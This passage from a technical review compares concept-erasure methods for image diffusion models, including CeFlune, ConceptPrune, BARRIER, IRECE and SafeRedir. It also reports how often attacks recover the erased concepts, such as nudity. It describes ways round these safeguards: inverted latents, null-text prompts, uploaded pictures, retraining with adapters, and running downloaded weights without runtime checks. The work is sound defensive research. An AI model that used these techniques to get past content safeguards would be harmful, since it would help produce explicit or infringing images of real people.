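Co-Erasing preserved fewer than half of the cameras, while UCE preserved 87.30%. Yet their FID scores are almost the same, because few ordinary captions describe anything close to a gun.

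Text-based methods also degrade concepts outside their target, as ESD's and UCE's results for goldfish show. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) studies this damage in ESD, UCE and three other methods. But Co-Erasing's results suggest that using pictures can make it considerably worse.

TICoE shows that training on pictures need not harm look-alikes, at least for these objects. But its advantage depends on its settings. Halving the weight of the picture features lowered its preservation score from 92.1% to 71.4%, doubling the weight lowered it to 79.4%, and training on 100 pictures instead of 200 lowered it to 74.6%. Li, Xiong and colleagues chose the settings with the highest preservation score, so a new concept might need its own tuning.

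Training on examples of neighbouring concepts seems to help preserve them. ACE's training includes related characters suggested by a language model, and the match between other characters' pictures and their names fell only from 0.301 to 0.295. Without the correction for related concepts, it fell to 0.254. Adaptive Noise Sampling improved utility without such examples. When used with Receler, it raised a classifier's accuracy on nine other kinds of object from 72.5% to 79.9%, although those objects, which include golf balls and French horns, are mostly not look-alikes.

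VisualErase has no published test on look-alikes, only FID and CLIP scores on ordinary captions. Its retention term probably protects some look-alikes better than others. For nudity, the counterparts are clothed people in the same poses, the kind of images that the training might otherwise damage. For Van Gogh's style, the counterparts are realistic pictures, so nothing in the retention term protects other painters. The training teaches the denoiser to turn swirling brushwork into something like a photograph, and the denoiser could easily do the same to a Monet.

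## Finding and changing the parts of the network that respond to a concept

VisualErase needs pictures of the concept, each paired with a matching picture without it. Other methods search the original model for the parts that produce the concept and change only those. A prompt, an uploaded picture and an inverted latent enter the denoiser in different ways, but largely the same weights process all of them. If the model needs a certain set of weights to form a parachute, changing those weights should prevent the parachute whichever input is used. The argument is clearest for pruning, which sets weights to zero, because a zero weight contributes nothing for any input.

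This works only if a concept depends on a limited set of weights and that set is the same for words and images.

### How CeFlune selects modules

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CeFlune, which adapts a procedure from brain imaging. A brain scan can locate the regions involved in a task by comparing activity during the task with activity at rest. CeFlune treats generation with the concept's prompt as the task and generation with null text as rest, and it compares linear modules instead of brain regions. Each linear module is a single weight matrix with its added constants.

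For each module, CeFlune measures how evenly activity is spread over the numbers going in and over those coming out. For a list of numbers h, the measure is in effect

ψ(h) = (share of non-zero entries) · Σ|h_n| / ‖h‖

The module's response is ψ of its output minus ψ of its input. The entries (1, 1, 1, 1) give ψ = 2, while (2, 0, 0, 0) give ψ = 0.25. Multiplying every entry by three doesn't change ψ, so the measure cannot detect a module that only becomes more active when the concept is present.

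CeFlune records this response at every generation step, once with a prompt such as "parachute" and once with null text, which gives two curves. It averages each curve over 60 random seeds and computes the Spearman correlation between them, which depends only on the order of the values. CeFlune selects the modules whose correlation is not statistically significant at the 5% level, which with 50 steps means a correlation between about −0.28 and 0.28.

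Oddly, this rule makes CeFlune skip a module if the concept raises its response by the same amount at every step, because the order of the responses stays the same. The rule also puts a module at a disadvantage if the concept reverses its response curve. The correlation is then significantly negative, and CeFlune selects the module only when fewer than two others qualify.

The selection also needs many seeds to become stable. For parachutes, Li and colleagues compared the modules selected using smaller samples of seeds with those selected using all 60, measuring overlap as the percentage of modules in either set that appeared in both. The average overlap was 45% with 20 seeds and 83% with 50. Since the smaller samples were part of the 60, these figures don't show whether 60 new seeds would select the same modules.

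### The four losses

CeFlune retrains the selected modules for 600 small updates and freezes everything else. Each update adds noise to an ordinary picture unrelated to the concept. The losses compare the trained model's prediction for the concept's prompt, ê_θ(c), with the frozen original's predictions, ê₀. In the table, u = ê₀(c) − ê₀(∅) is the concept direction, cos is cosine similarity, and ⊥ marks the part of a prediction perpendicular to u. The module responses r are defined as above but rescaled for the module's size.

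| Loss | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance away from the concept | 1 − cos(ê_θ(c), ê₀(c) − η · u) | 1 |
| Preservation of the orthogonal part | 1 − cos(ê_θ(c)⊥, ê₀(c)⊥) | 3 |
| Repulsion from the concept direction | cos(ê_θ(c) − ê₀(∅), u) | 1 |
| Alignment with the null-text response | Σ [r_θ(c) − r₀(∅)]² over the selected modules | 0.1 |

The first loss uses ESD's target in a different form. With η = 7.5, ê₀(c) − η · u equals ESD's target with a strength of 6.5. The second loss keeps the rest of the prediction pointing in the same direction as before, to protect the parts of the image unrelated to the concept.

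Both losses constrain only directions, so a model can satisfy them without changing its prediction along the concept direction. Suppose that along the concept direction the original predicts −0.5 with null text and −0.2 with "parachute", and that in one other direction it predicts 1.0 in both cases. With η = 2, the target is (−0.8, 1.0). A trained model that predicted (−0.2, 0.25) would point in the same direction as the target, so the guidance loss would be zero. The preservation loss would also be zero, because 0.25 and 1.0 have the same sign. Yet along the concept direction the model would still predict −0.2, as the original did for "parachute".

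The repulsion loss fixes this problem by measuring the direction from the null-text prediction. The loss is about 0.37 for the faulty prediction and −1 for the target, so training favours the target.

The alignment loss trains each selected module in the network to respond to the concept's prompt the way the original module responded to null text.

All four losses use the trained model's prediction for the concept's prompt, and none uses its prediction with null text. The training pictures don't show the concept, so unlike VisualErase, CeFlune never trains the denoiser to remove a parachute that is already in the latent. It can protect against image-based attacks only if the retrained modules also help generate the parachute when it comes from a picture.

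### The parachute case and the cost to other images

Li and colleagues tested CeFlune by removing parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. CeFlune selected 6 modules with 11.17 million parameters, about 1% of the model, while ESD changed 120 modules with 815.56 million parameters, or 76%. The removal rate below is the share of images in which a classifier found no parachute. The CLIP score comes from 200 ordinary captions, on which the original model scored 25.75. CPE adds small trained gates to the attention layers.

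| Method | Modules | Parameters (millions) | Removal (%) | CLIP score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 120 | 815.56 | 90.0 | 25.09 | 3.5 hours |
| STEREO | 120 | 815.56 | 98.5 | 24.17 | 2.7 hours |
| UCE | 32 | 19.17 | 70.5 | 25.91 | 1.4 seconds |
| AdvUnlearn | 6 | 7.09 | 98.5 | 25.59 | 53 hours |
| ConceptPrune | 16 | 0.99 | 93.5 | 25.34 | 23 minutes |
| CPE | 32 | 0.08 | 100.0 | 25.85 | 17 minutes |
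| CeFlune | 6 | 11.17 | 100.0 | 19.58 | 36 minutes |

CeFlune removed every parachute, but its CLIP score fell to 19.58, by far the lowest in the table. This is serious damage, since a model that had stopped producing even unrelated objects scored about 14 in the same tests. AdvUnlearn also changed six modules, without searching for the concept's location, and kept its score at 25.59, so the number of modules changed is a poor guide to the side effects.

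CeFlune usually did less damage. For the other five concepts the CLIP score stayed between 25.14 and 26.19, and on Stable Diffusion 3 removing parachutes lowered it only from 25.37 to 24.55. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. Over all six concepts on version 1.4, CeFlune averaged 96.83% removal with a CLIP score of 24.57, almost the same as STEREO's 96.33% and 24.74.

Removal worked less well on some other models. It averaged 93.2% on FLUX, 76.8% on Stable Diffusion 2 and 74.6% on Stable Diffusion XL.

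CeFlune is also less effective when it removes several concepts together. Its average score for nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks and parachutes was 96.2% when each concept had its own model, but 83.9% when they were removed together. Most of the drop came from nudity, which fell from 94.0% to 65.0%, and churches, which fell from 88.0% to 67.0%. This may be because concepts share modules. Among 40 concepts, some pairs from different categories had an overlap of 0.71, which for two sets of six modules would mean five in common.

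Removing Van Gogh's style with CeFlune also affected other painters' styles. A classifier failed to find the right style in 22.8% of pictures in five other artists' styles, up from 6.2% for the original model. ESD did worse on this measure, at 37.0%, but better on CLIP score, which fell from 31.54 to 29.05 with ESD and to 24.93 with CeFlune. Li and colleagues describe generation of related and unrelated concepts as largely intact, which is hard to reconcile with CeFlune's drop in CLIP score.

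### What the ablations say about location

To test the design, Li and colleagues changed one part of CeFlune at a time and attacked each version with IVO, their own white-box attack. IVO starts from an inverted picture of the concept, adjusts the latent, and keeps the concept's name in the prompt. The figures are averages over the six concepts.

| Version | Removal (%) | CLIP score | IVO success (%) |
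|---|---|---|---|
| Full CeFlune | 96.83 | 24.57 | 43.54 |
| Random modules, same number | 67.11 | 25.09 | 88.61 |
| Random modules, similar parameter count | 74.47 | 25.16 | 85.42 |
| Selected modules set to zero | 87.50 | 21.47 | 88.33 |
| No guidance loss | 89.42 | 25.26 | 55.00 |
| No preservation loss | 96.25 | 25.46 | 51.67 |
| No repulsion loss | 71.58 | 25.80 | 95.63 |
| No alignment loss | 93.25 | 24.75 | 56.67 |

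The choice of modules matters, since retraining random ones left IVO's success rate about twice as high as retraining the selected ones. But this doesn't show the selected modules are specific to the concept. They may have more influence on every picture, which would also fit the damage in the parachute case. A better control would be to remove parachutes by retraining the modules selected for a different concept, such as churches.

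The result for zeroed modules is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a concept has a specific location in the network. Setting the selected modules' weights to zero removed the concept from 87.5% of ordinary images, but IVO still succeeded in 88.33% of attempts. The rest of the network could evidently produce the concept without these modules, so they look like effective places to counteract it, but not the place where the model stores it.

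Repulsion was the most important of the four losses, as the worked example suggests. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Halving the weight of the preservation loss raised IVO's success rate to 57.08%, but reducing it to a quarter lowered the rate to 42.71%, so differences of about ten points may be noise. Quadrupling the repulsion weight improved on the default settings, raising removal to 98.50% and the CLIP score to 25.42 while lowering IVO's success rate to 39.38%.

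Further training easily reversed CeFlune's removal of Van Gogh's style, so there is no sign that the method had destroyed it. When Li and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 2,000 Van Gogh pictures, the removal rate fell from 99% to 6.5% after 50 steps and to zero after 100. At that point, AdvUnlearn's model still left the style out of 72.5% of images, while four other models, including those from ESD and UCE, did so in 1.5% to 18.5%.

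### Pruning

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, remove weights without any training. They consider one matrix in each of the denoiser's 16 feed-forward layers, which process each image region separately. The model first runs on pairs of prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat". Each weight w then gets a score for each set of prompts:

|w| · ‖x‖

where x lists the inputs that the weight received. If w is 0.5 and ‖x‖ is 4 with the style and 3 without it, the scores are 2.0 and 1.5. ConceptPrune sets a weight to zero if its score with the concept is among the highest in its row and exceeds its score without the concept. For most concepts it collects these weights over the first 10 of 50 denoising steps. They make up roughly 0.12% of the model.

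On the standard set of 4,703 inappropriate prompts, ConceptPrune reduced the number that produced nudity from 796 to 47. UnlearnDiffAtk still recovered nudity in 64.8% of attempts and parachutes in 34%. It recovered Van Gogh's style in only 2% when success required Van Gogh to be the classifier's top prediction. Removing the English springer also removed some related dog breeds, so the pruned weights were not specific to that breed.

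The paper tests only text attacks. In the REFORGE tests, ConceptPrune failed to remove parachutes even before the attack. Li and colleagues measured 93.5% removal of parachutes with the same method, which suggests that REFORGE's figures may reflect the particular model it tested more than pruning in general. But image-side attacks also worked when removal had succeeded. Against ConceptPrune, RECALL succeeded in 73.54% of attempts and IVO succeeded in 68.96%, averaged over six concepts.

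Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, first asked why hostile prompts get past ESD. They compared the original model with ESD's and identified the five units in each layer whose activity had dropped most on the concept's prompts. Hostile prompts changed the activity of these units more than they changed other units, and often reactivated them. ESD had made the units inactive for the concept's usual wording but left in place the connections that could activate them.

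Their remedy learns which connections to cut. It multiplies each weight by

M = 1 / (1 + e^(−10m))

and trains only m, using ESD's loss. Since m starts at 1, M starts very close to 1 and the model is almost unchanged. After training, the method sets every weight with M at or below 0.5 to zero and restores the others to their original values. For nudity it removed about 0.0012% of the weights. UnlearnDiffAtk's success fell from 60% for ESD to 14%, and FID improved slightly from 14.32 to 13.60.

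The gains were less consistent for objects. UnlearnDiffAtk's success on parachutes fell from 36% to 20%, but P4D's rose from 18% to 26%. The first version of *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* reported an improvement of nearly 40% for nudity and 30% for styles, while the later conference version reported about 30% for both.

Some of the benefit may depend little on finding the concept. Yang and colleagues also removed the smallest 10% of all weights, regardless of the concept, before or after running ESD. This improved robustness too, though less than the learned mask did. Directly removing the marked units raised FID to 17.31, probably because they contribute to other concepts as well. Their tests, like those in the ConceptPrune paper, used only text attacks.

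### BARRIER's bounded regions

In *BARRIER*, Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) look for a region of activity instead of a set of weights. For nudity, they generated 800 nude and 800 clothed pictures and recorded the activations entering each cross-attention matrix. They found the 64 directions in which the activations for nude pictures varied most. In each direction, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile forms the region in which unlearning may act. The method protects the ranges on either side, out to the most extreme values in either set of pictures.

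BARRIER penalises weight changes by the effect they could have in the protected ranges. In a single direction, if a weight changes by v and the protected range runs from p to q, the layer's output changes by an amount between v · p and v · q. The penalty for that range is

(v · p)² + (v · q)²

which is at least as large as the square of any change within it. This is an application of interval arithmetic, which computes with whole ranges instead of single values. Further terms penalise changes to the average output and to all the remaining directions.

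Suppose the region for nudity runs from −2 to 2 and the protected ranges extend to −5 and 5. With v = 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2 inside the region and by up to 0.5 in the protected ranges. The penalty for the upper range is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, which guarantees that the change there is at most √0.29, about 0.54. Because the layer is linear, the change grows with distance from the centre, so limiting it outside the region also limits it inside. Miksa and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between protection and removal.

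To remove nudity, BARRIER trains the model to make the same prediction when prompted for a nude person as when prompted for a clothed one. Nudity detections on the standard prompts fell from 743 to 17, while FID rose from 14.10 to 16.61. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced nudity in tests following STEREO's set-up.

| Method | Plain prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Learned embedding |
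|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 3.15 | 43.15 | 35.79 | 86.31 |
| UCE | 20.00 | 70.52 | 35.78 | 70.52 |
| MACE | 6.31 | 41.93 | 5.26 | 66.31 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05 | 3.40 | 0.00 | 66.31 |
| STEREO | 1.05 | 4.21 | 2.10 | 4.21 |
| BARRIER | 3.15 | 37.89 | 16.84 | 13.68 |

BARRIER's best result is against learned embeddings, where only STEREO did better. That result is impressive for a method that never searches for attacks. But all three attacks enter through the text input, and the guarantee covers only what the model should keep. Miksa and colleagues state that it does not show whether the concept is gone.

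The training gives little reason to expect resistance to image-based attacks. The latents come from nude pictures, but the target is the model's prediction for the same latent when the prompt mentions clothes. If the picture is only lightly noised, that prediction may still reproduce most of it. The training also does not cover null text.

The exact shape of the region may not matter much. In tests on a small image generator with ten classes, Miksa and colleagues replaced the measured widths of the protected ranges with a single fixed width. The removal rate was 97.7%, compared with 97.6% for the measured widths, and the other classes survived equally well. They chose which layers to constrain by following earlier work or by trial, so BARRIER doesn't solve the problem of finding the right part of the network.

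### Selection by text

All four methods use prompts to decide where or how to intervene. CeFlune and ConceptPrune compare responses to prompts, the learned mask uses ESD's loss for the concept's name, and BARRIER takes its activations from prompted images. They could therefore miss modules that respond to the concept only when it is given as an image.

The objection is weaker than it first looks, at least for CeFlune. At the first generation steps the latent is almost pure noise, so the two response curves differ only because of the words. As the prompted run continues, a parachute takes shape in the latent, so the later part of the curve can reflect modules that respond to the image. But the comparison cannot separate the influence of the word from that of the image, because the parachute appears only when the word is in the prompt. It might still miss a module that handles parachute shapes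 mainly when the prompt is empty.

None of these studies checks whether the selection changes when the concept is given as an image instead of a prompt. A simple test would be to add noise to both images in each VisualErase pair, run the original model on them with null text, and select the modules that respond differently to the two. If most of those modules had also been selected using the prompt, the objection would be much weaker.

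The closest evidence concerns memorised pictures, which are training images that a model reproduces almost exactly. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf et al., 2025) tested two pruning methods, NeMo and Wanda, that use each picture's prompt to choose which weights to prune. Wanda uses the same kind of score as ConceptPrune. When given the prompts, models pruned with NeMo reproduced 20% of the memorised pictures, and models pruned with Wanda reproduced none. When given text embeddings fitted to the pictures, they reproduced 99% and 72%.

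Fitting an embedding could in principle make a model produce any picture, so Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same 50-step search on pictures that the model had not memorised. The search reproduced almost none of them, and needed more than 500 steps to reproduce them reliably. The pruned models had therefore kept the memorised pictures. UnlearnDiffAtk failed to recover the memorised pictures, so testing with that attack alone would have made pruning look successful.

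They also found that different embeddings could produce the same picture through different patterns of activity, and that the two pruning methods chose inconsistent sets of weights for the same picture. Both findings suggest that there is no single location that every input must pass through. Removal became more reliable when they trained the whole denoiser against fitted embeddings instead of searching for one.

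That study looked at memorised pictures, which are much narrower than a concept such as nudity, and used only text embeddings as inputs, so the result may not carry over directly. But if two text inputs can reach the same picture by different paths, it is risky to assume that a word and an image input for the same concept must take the same path.

CeFlune's results do not settle this objection. Of nine methods, CeFlune had the lowest average attack success rate across five attacks, including two that use images, RECALL and IVO. But both of these attacks keep the concept's name in the prompt, so the modules that CeFlune selected with that name are probably involved. An inverted latent with null text would test the objection much more directly, but Li and colleagues did not try one.

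## Safeguards that act during generation

All the defences described so far change the generator's weights before anyone uses it. A safeguard can instead leave the weights alone and intervene while the generator makes an image. It then has access to the actual latent, which may already contain the concept if the user supplied a picture. With training, developers have to anticipate such inputs.

### How IRECE covers a concept with noise

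Weng and colleagues proposed the safeguard IRECE alongside M-ErasureBench. It runs on top of an erased model, needs no training and acts only once, at step 781 on the thousand-step noise scale. Generation runs down from near step 1,000, so this is about a fifth of the way through. In Stable Diffusion's schedule, a is about 0.04 at that step, so the latent contains the picture at about a fifth of its full amplitude.

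At that step, IRECE gives the denoiser the concept's name, whatever the user typed, and reads the cross-attention maps. These show how strongly each image region responds to the name. The layers work at different resolutions, so IRECE enlarges the maps to a common size and adds them together. Wherever the total A reaches a threshold τ, the mask M is 1, and elsewhere it is 0. With x for the current latent and ξ for fresh random noise, the new latent is

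x\* = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ ξ

where ⊙ multiplies position by position. The erased model then continues from x\* with the user's own prompt.

Weng and colleagues set τ to 0.4. The example below applies this to a grid of four positions with made-up values. It assumes the attention totals are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which the published formula leaves out.

| Position | Attention A | Mask M | Latent x | Fresh noise ξ | New latent x\* |
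|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.10 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.1 | 0.8 |
| Top right | 0.35 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Bottom left | 0.40 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0.90 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the bottom row held an airplane, its trace is now gone and the top row is unchanged. A threshold of 0.3 would also have erased the top right, which might be sky. A threshold of 0.5 would have kept the bottom left, perhaps with part of a wing.

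The patch of noise blends in because the rest of the latent is still mostly noise, and the remaining steps fill the patch to match its surroundings. Weng and colleagues found that intervening earlier disrupts the structure of the whole image. Intervening later leaves too few steps to blend the patch in and often removes the concept incompletely.

### What IRECE achieves

The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector found the removed object, first without IRECE and then with it. The attacker supplied an inverted latent with null text. The last column repeats the rates for plain prompts without IRECE.

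| Method | White-box | Black-box | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9 / 35.1 | 57.3 / 29.0 | 26.5 |
| Receler | 94.4 / 42.2 | 79.0 / 37.9 | 15.0 |
| UCE | 94.9 / 54.4 | 95.2 / 54.7 | 18.5 |

The abstract's figure of "up to 40%" understates the reductions. White-box attack success rates fell by 57.8, 52.2 and 40.5 points, so 40 points is roughly the smallest drop. Between a third and just over half of the white-box attempts still succeeded.

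UCE probably does worst because IRECE only removes the trace of the object, and the model still has to fill the gap. UCE leaves the model almost unchanged when the prompt is empty, so it can easily put an airplane back into an empty patch of sky. The attention maps are a less likely cause, because UCE's white-box and black-box results are nearly identical even though, according to the published algorithm, IRECE takes the maps from the erased model in the first case and from the original in the second.

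The return rate also varied by object. With ESD in the white-box case, trucks returned in 9.3% of images and automobiles in 62.7%. In Weng and colleagues' examples, five classes, including airplanes and trucks, almost vanished, while the other five, including cats and automobiles, turned into something else. ESD's return rates average 24.5% for the first group and 45.7% for the second. Some replacements were probably the same kind of object as the original.

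IRECE also changes which prompt works best for the attacker. Null text was the strongest choice against ESD alone, but once IRECE was added, white-box attackers did better with the object's name, which succeeded in 44.2% of attempts. The name presumably guides what the model draws in the gap. This makes 44.2% a fairer estimate of ESD's remaining weakness than 35.1%.

The tests covered only objects, which occupy a definite part of the picture. An artist's style spreads across the whole image, so a mask would have to cover most of it. It is also unclear how much the method damages harmless images, because the algorithm doesn't check whether the concept is present. If IRECE rescales each map to its own maximum, some part of every image will exceed the threshold. Weng and colleagues judged the effect on the rest of the picture from examples, all of which contained the concept.

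With its published setting, IRECE acts at step 781, so it would not act on ordinary uploads edited at the noise levels that worked best for SDEdit. Those levels, 0.3 to 0.6, correspond roughly to starting at steps 300 to 600 and counting down. A service could choose a later step for uploads, but that might bring back the artefacts and incomplete removal that Weng and colleagues saw with late intervention.

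### SafeRedir and concepts that arrive as images

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRedir*, intervene through the prompt instead of the latent. The first author, Renyang Liu, also worked on RECALL and REFORGE. SafeRedir normally runs on an unmodified Stable Diffusion. At each step, a small added network reads the encoded prompt, the latent and the step number, and judges whether the image is becoming unsafe. If it is, the network shifts the word vectors that guide the denoiser. A vector p becomes

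p + s · α · m · ‖p‖ · d

where d is a direction of length 1 towards a safe meaning, α is the strength of the shift and m marks how far the word is responsible. The network predicts all three, with α and m between 0 and 1, while s is fixed at 1.5 for nudity. Suppose the vector for "naked" has length 10, with α = 0.4 and m = 1. It moves by 1.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 6 units. The vector for "beach" in the same prompt, with m = 0, stays where it is. The network learned these shifts from 600 pairs of prompts, such as one about a naked woman on a beach and the same prompt with a well-clothed woman.

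With SafeRedir, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was 9.38% on nudity and 3.12% on churches, but 50.16% on Van Gogh's style. SafeRedir can also run on top of a concept-erased model. For nudity, adding it to ESD lowered the attack's success rate from 56.25% to zero, and adding it to UCE lowered the rate from 82.81% to 12.50%. The module takes up 50 MB and adds less than 1.5% to generation time.

In all of these tests, the attacker controlled only the prompt, and generation started from random noise rather than a supplied image. The tests therefore do not show whether SafeRedir would stop an image-based attack. That would depend on how well its detector and its correction each work against one.

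The detector has a reasonable chance of catching an image-based attack because its input includes the latent. In ordinary generation, a version given only the latent did no better than random guessing in the noisy early steps. A latent computed from a picture contains the concept from the start, which could make detection easier. But each training latent was generated from the prompt it was paired with, so the training data included few explicit latents with innocent prompts.

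The reported detection rates are also hard to interpret because SafeRedir acts as soon as the detector flags any one step. The latent-only version caught 90.12% of a set of hostile prompts this way, although it flagged only 42.37% of the individual steps. A detector that randomly flagged half of all steps would, over 50 steps, catch nearly every prompt, harmful or harmless. Liu and colleagues name false alarms as a risk, but SafeRedir's images for harmless prompts are of good quality, which suggests that serious false alarms are uncommon.

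The correction is likely to be the weaker part, because it changes only the word vectors and leaves the concept in the latent. AdvUnlearn also acts only through the text, and image-based attacks often got past it. With null text, there is no concept word to shift. A shift might still help by accident, since even a harmless word in the prompt weakened inverted latents in M-ErasureBench. Stopping the run when the detector fires would be safer, because that doesn't depend on the prompt's influence over the picture.

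*Concept Corrector* (2025) checks for the concept at two set points during generation, using either a simple detector or a vision-language model. If it finds the concept, it corrects the image through the attention layers. The correction must be stronger after the second check because the image is closer to completion, which fits what Weng and colleagues found about late intervention.

### Screening pictures before, during and after generation

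Screening uploads is the most direct defence against image-side attacks. A standard classifier should recognise an ordinary nude photograph, but other inputs are harder to detect. REFORGE builds its attack pictures from a coarse version of the reference, which a classifier may not flag as explicit. A photograph of a clothed person contains nothing to flag, even if the user wants the model to undress them, and an inverted latent looks much like noise.

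Screening the finished image avoids these problems because it doesn't matter how the concept got in. Its drawbacks are extra computation and false alarms. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both on five recent open models, using 10,000 text prompts about pornography, gore and protected cartoon characters, along with harmless ones. Without any safeguard, 43% to 56% of requests produced unsafe images. Conventional prompt and output classifiers together cut this to between 1.2% and 3.0%, counting a blocked request as safe.

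The conventional system also blocked 9.3% to 10.6% of harmless prompts. Much of this probably came from the prompt classifier, which wrongly flagged 8.0% of them on its own. Many of the harmless prompts were deliberately borderline, such as descriptions of characters that merely resemble a protected one, so the rate should be lower in everyday use. An output check alone might do better, but Wang and colleagues did not test one separately.

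InGuard reads the generator's internal representations. It blocks the worst prompts, adjusts the encoding of doubtful ones and checks the latent about halfway through generation. Unsafe images fell to 1.2% to 2.1% of requests, while InGuard blocked or noticeably altered only 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests. The remaining failure rates are far below IRECE's, but they were measured on ordinary text prompts, not on attacks with inverted latents.

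Checking halfway also saves computation. An output filter can reject an image only after the service has finished generating it, whereas InGuard's latent check avoided 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps on the requests it stopped. It was slightly less accurate than a check on the finished image, scoring 0.26 to 1.71 points lower on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

However, a noisy latent is difficult to inspect. In *FlowGuard*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary classifiers do little better than guess on half-finished images, and that the full decoder is slow and needs a lot of memory. They replaced the decoder with a linear formula, Wz + b, which turns a latent z into a rough picture good enough for a classifier trained on noisy images. This cut decoding time from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds and peak memory by more than 97%.

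Some checks during generation would miss a concept that arrives as an image. InGuard estimates the clean latent from the current one, so an uploaded nude should show up in the estimate almost immediately, unless the run starts after the checkpoint. The detector in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) compares the denoiser's activity under the prompt with its activity under null text. If the user's prompt is empty, the two are identical and the comparison carries no information. There are no published results for any of these systems on image inputs, so their performance there has to be inferred from their designs.

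### Hosted services and downloaded models

All these safeguards work only if whoever runs the model leaves them on. A hosted service can keep them on because its users see only the interface, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore rule out external detectors and guidance during generation as defences for released weights in *OPSD-Erase*, and edit the weights instead. They don't claim to stop attackers who retrain the model.

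The downloadable case matters. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of 40.6 million images from Civitai, a site for sharing open image models and their output. The share flagged as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

This condition also affects how to read IRECE's results. The white-box figures are for an attacker who has the erased model's weights but leaves IRECE running. That could happen if a service used a publicly released erased model, but otherwise the attacker would omit IRECE. The black-box rates of 29.0% to 54.7% are more relevant to a service that keeps its weights private. They may still overstate the risk for most services, which accept pictures but not latents.

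Removing SafeRedir leaves an unmodified Stable Diffusion, which is fully capable of producing the concept, while removing IRECE leaves an erased model that still resists plain prompts as well as it did before IRECE was added. However, one version of IRECE reads its attention maps from the original model. Releasing that version for download would defeat its purpose, because the package would have to include the original model, which can still produce the concept.

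## Comparing the defences under the same attacks

Developers have mostly tested the defences described so far with their own prompts and attacks, so the published rates can't be used to rank the defences. In the CeFlune paper of November 2026, Li and colleagues used nine unlearning methods to remove six concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then ran the same five attacks against every resulting model. The concepts were nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench. With 80 prompts per concept, each success rate is calculated from 480 attempts.

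Ring-A-Bell, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk change the text prompt, RECALL changes an uploaded image, and IVO changes the initial latent. All except Ring-A-Bell need white-box access. The table gives attack success rates (%) for five of the methods. The "no attack" column gives the share of images that showed the concept under plain prompts, measured on the 200 prompts per concept from which the 80 came.

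| Method | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Text average | RECALL | IVO | Image and latent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.0 | 18.5 | 6.9 | 58.1 | 27.8 | 85.6 | 94.2 | 89.9 |
| AEGIS | 25.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 72.5 | 33.9 | 96.7 | 97.3 | 97.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 6.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 25.7 | 10.2 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 59.8 |
| STEREO | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 24.8 | 10.2 | 50.2 | 59.6 | 54.9 |
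| CeFlune | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 26.6 | 10.0 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 44.3 |

CeFlune, AdvUnlearn and STEREO each average about 10% under the three text attacks. Their results differ more under RECALL and IVO, where CeFlune does best at 44.3%. A developer who tested only with text attacks would have no reason to prefer any of the three. The other four methods (UCE, RECE, SalUn and ConceptPrune) averaged 24% to 43% under the text attacks and 64% to 89% under RECALL and IVO.

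The text averages make these defences look stronger than they are, because two of the three text attacks barely worked. P4D did worse than the plain prompt against every method in the table except CeFlune, against which the two were about equal. Li and colleagues ran each attack with its public configuration or default settings, which may not suit concepts such as garbage trucks. An attacker limited to text would choose UnlearnDiffAtk. Under that attack alone, the three leading methods are still level, scoring between 24.8% and 26.6%, but the gap between text and image attacks shrinks. For CeFlune, it falls from 34 points to about 18.

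RECALL and IVO succeeded against AEGIS in over 96% of attempts, more often than against plain ESD. This is hard to reconcile with the AEGIS paper, where UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in only 8.45% of attempts. In the CeFlune tests, AEGIS's model produced nudity in 42.5% of images without any attack, so the removal had largely failed before the attacks began. The result is therefore weak evidence of how AEGIS performs when its removal has worked.

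Xiang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in the VisualErase paper, and AdvUnlearn and STEREO again differed clearly only under attacks that don't use prompts. On Van Gogh's style, the prompt-based UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 2% of attempts against AdvUnlearn and none against STEREO, while the prompt-free TINA+ succeeded in 68% and 46%. CeFlune and VisualErase did best against image-side attacks in their respective papers, but neither comparison includes both defences.

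### Extra tries and missing baselines

IVO gets thirty chances per prompt. It starts from five reference pictures, generates six images from each and counts a success if the detector finds the concept in any of them. CeFlune's model showed the concept in 3.2% of images without an attack. If thirty ordinary images were independent, at least one would show the concept in

1 − 0.968³⁰ ≈ 62%

of cases, which is more than IVO's 43.5%.

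The true figure for plain retries must be lower, because failures cluster on certain prompts. For ESD the same calculation gives 99%. But when Li and colleagues started IVO from random noise instead of pictures, it succeeded against ESD in only 60.8% of attempts, even though it still adjusted the latent. Starting from pictures raised the rate to 95.4%, so the pictures help against ESD. There is no such control for CeFlune, and some of its 43.5% may come from retries alone.

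Copying is a less likely explanation. IVO's images somewhat resembled the reference pictures, but fewer closely matched them than when the unmodified model started from latents computed from pictures.

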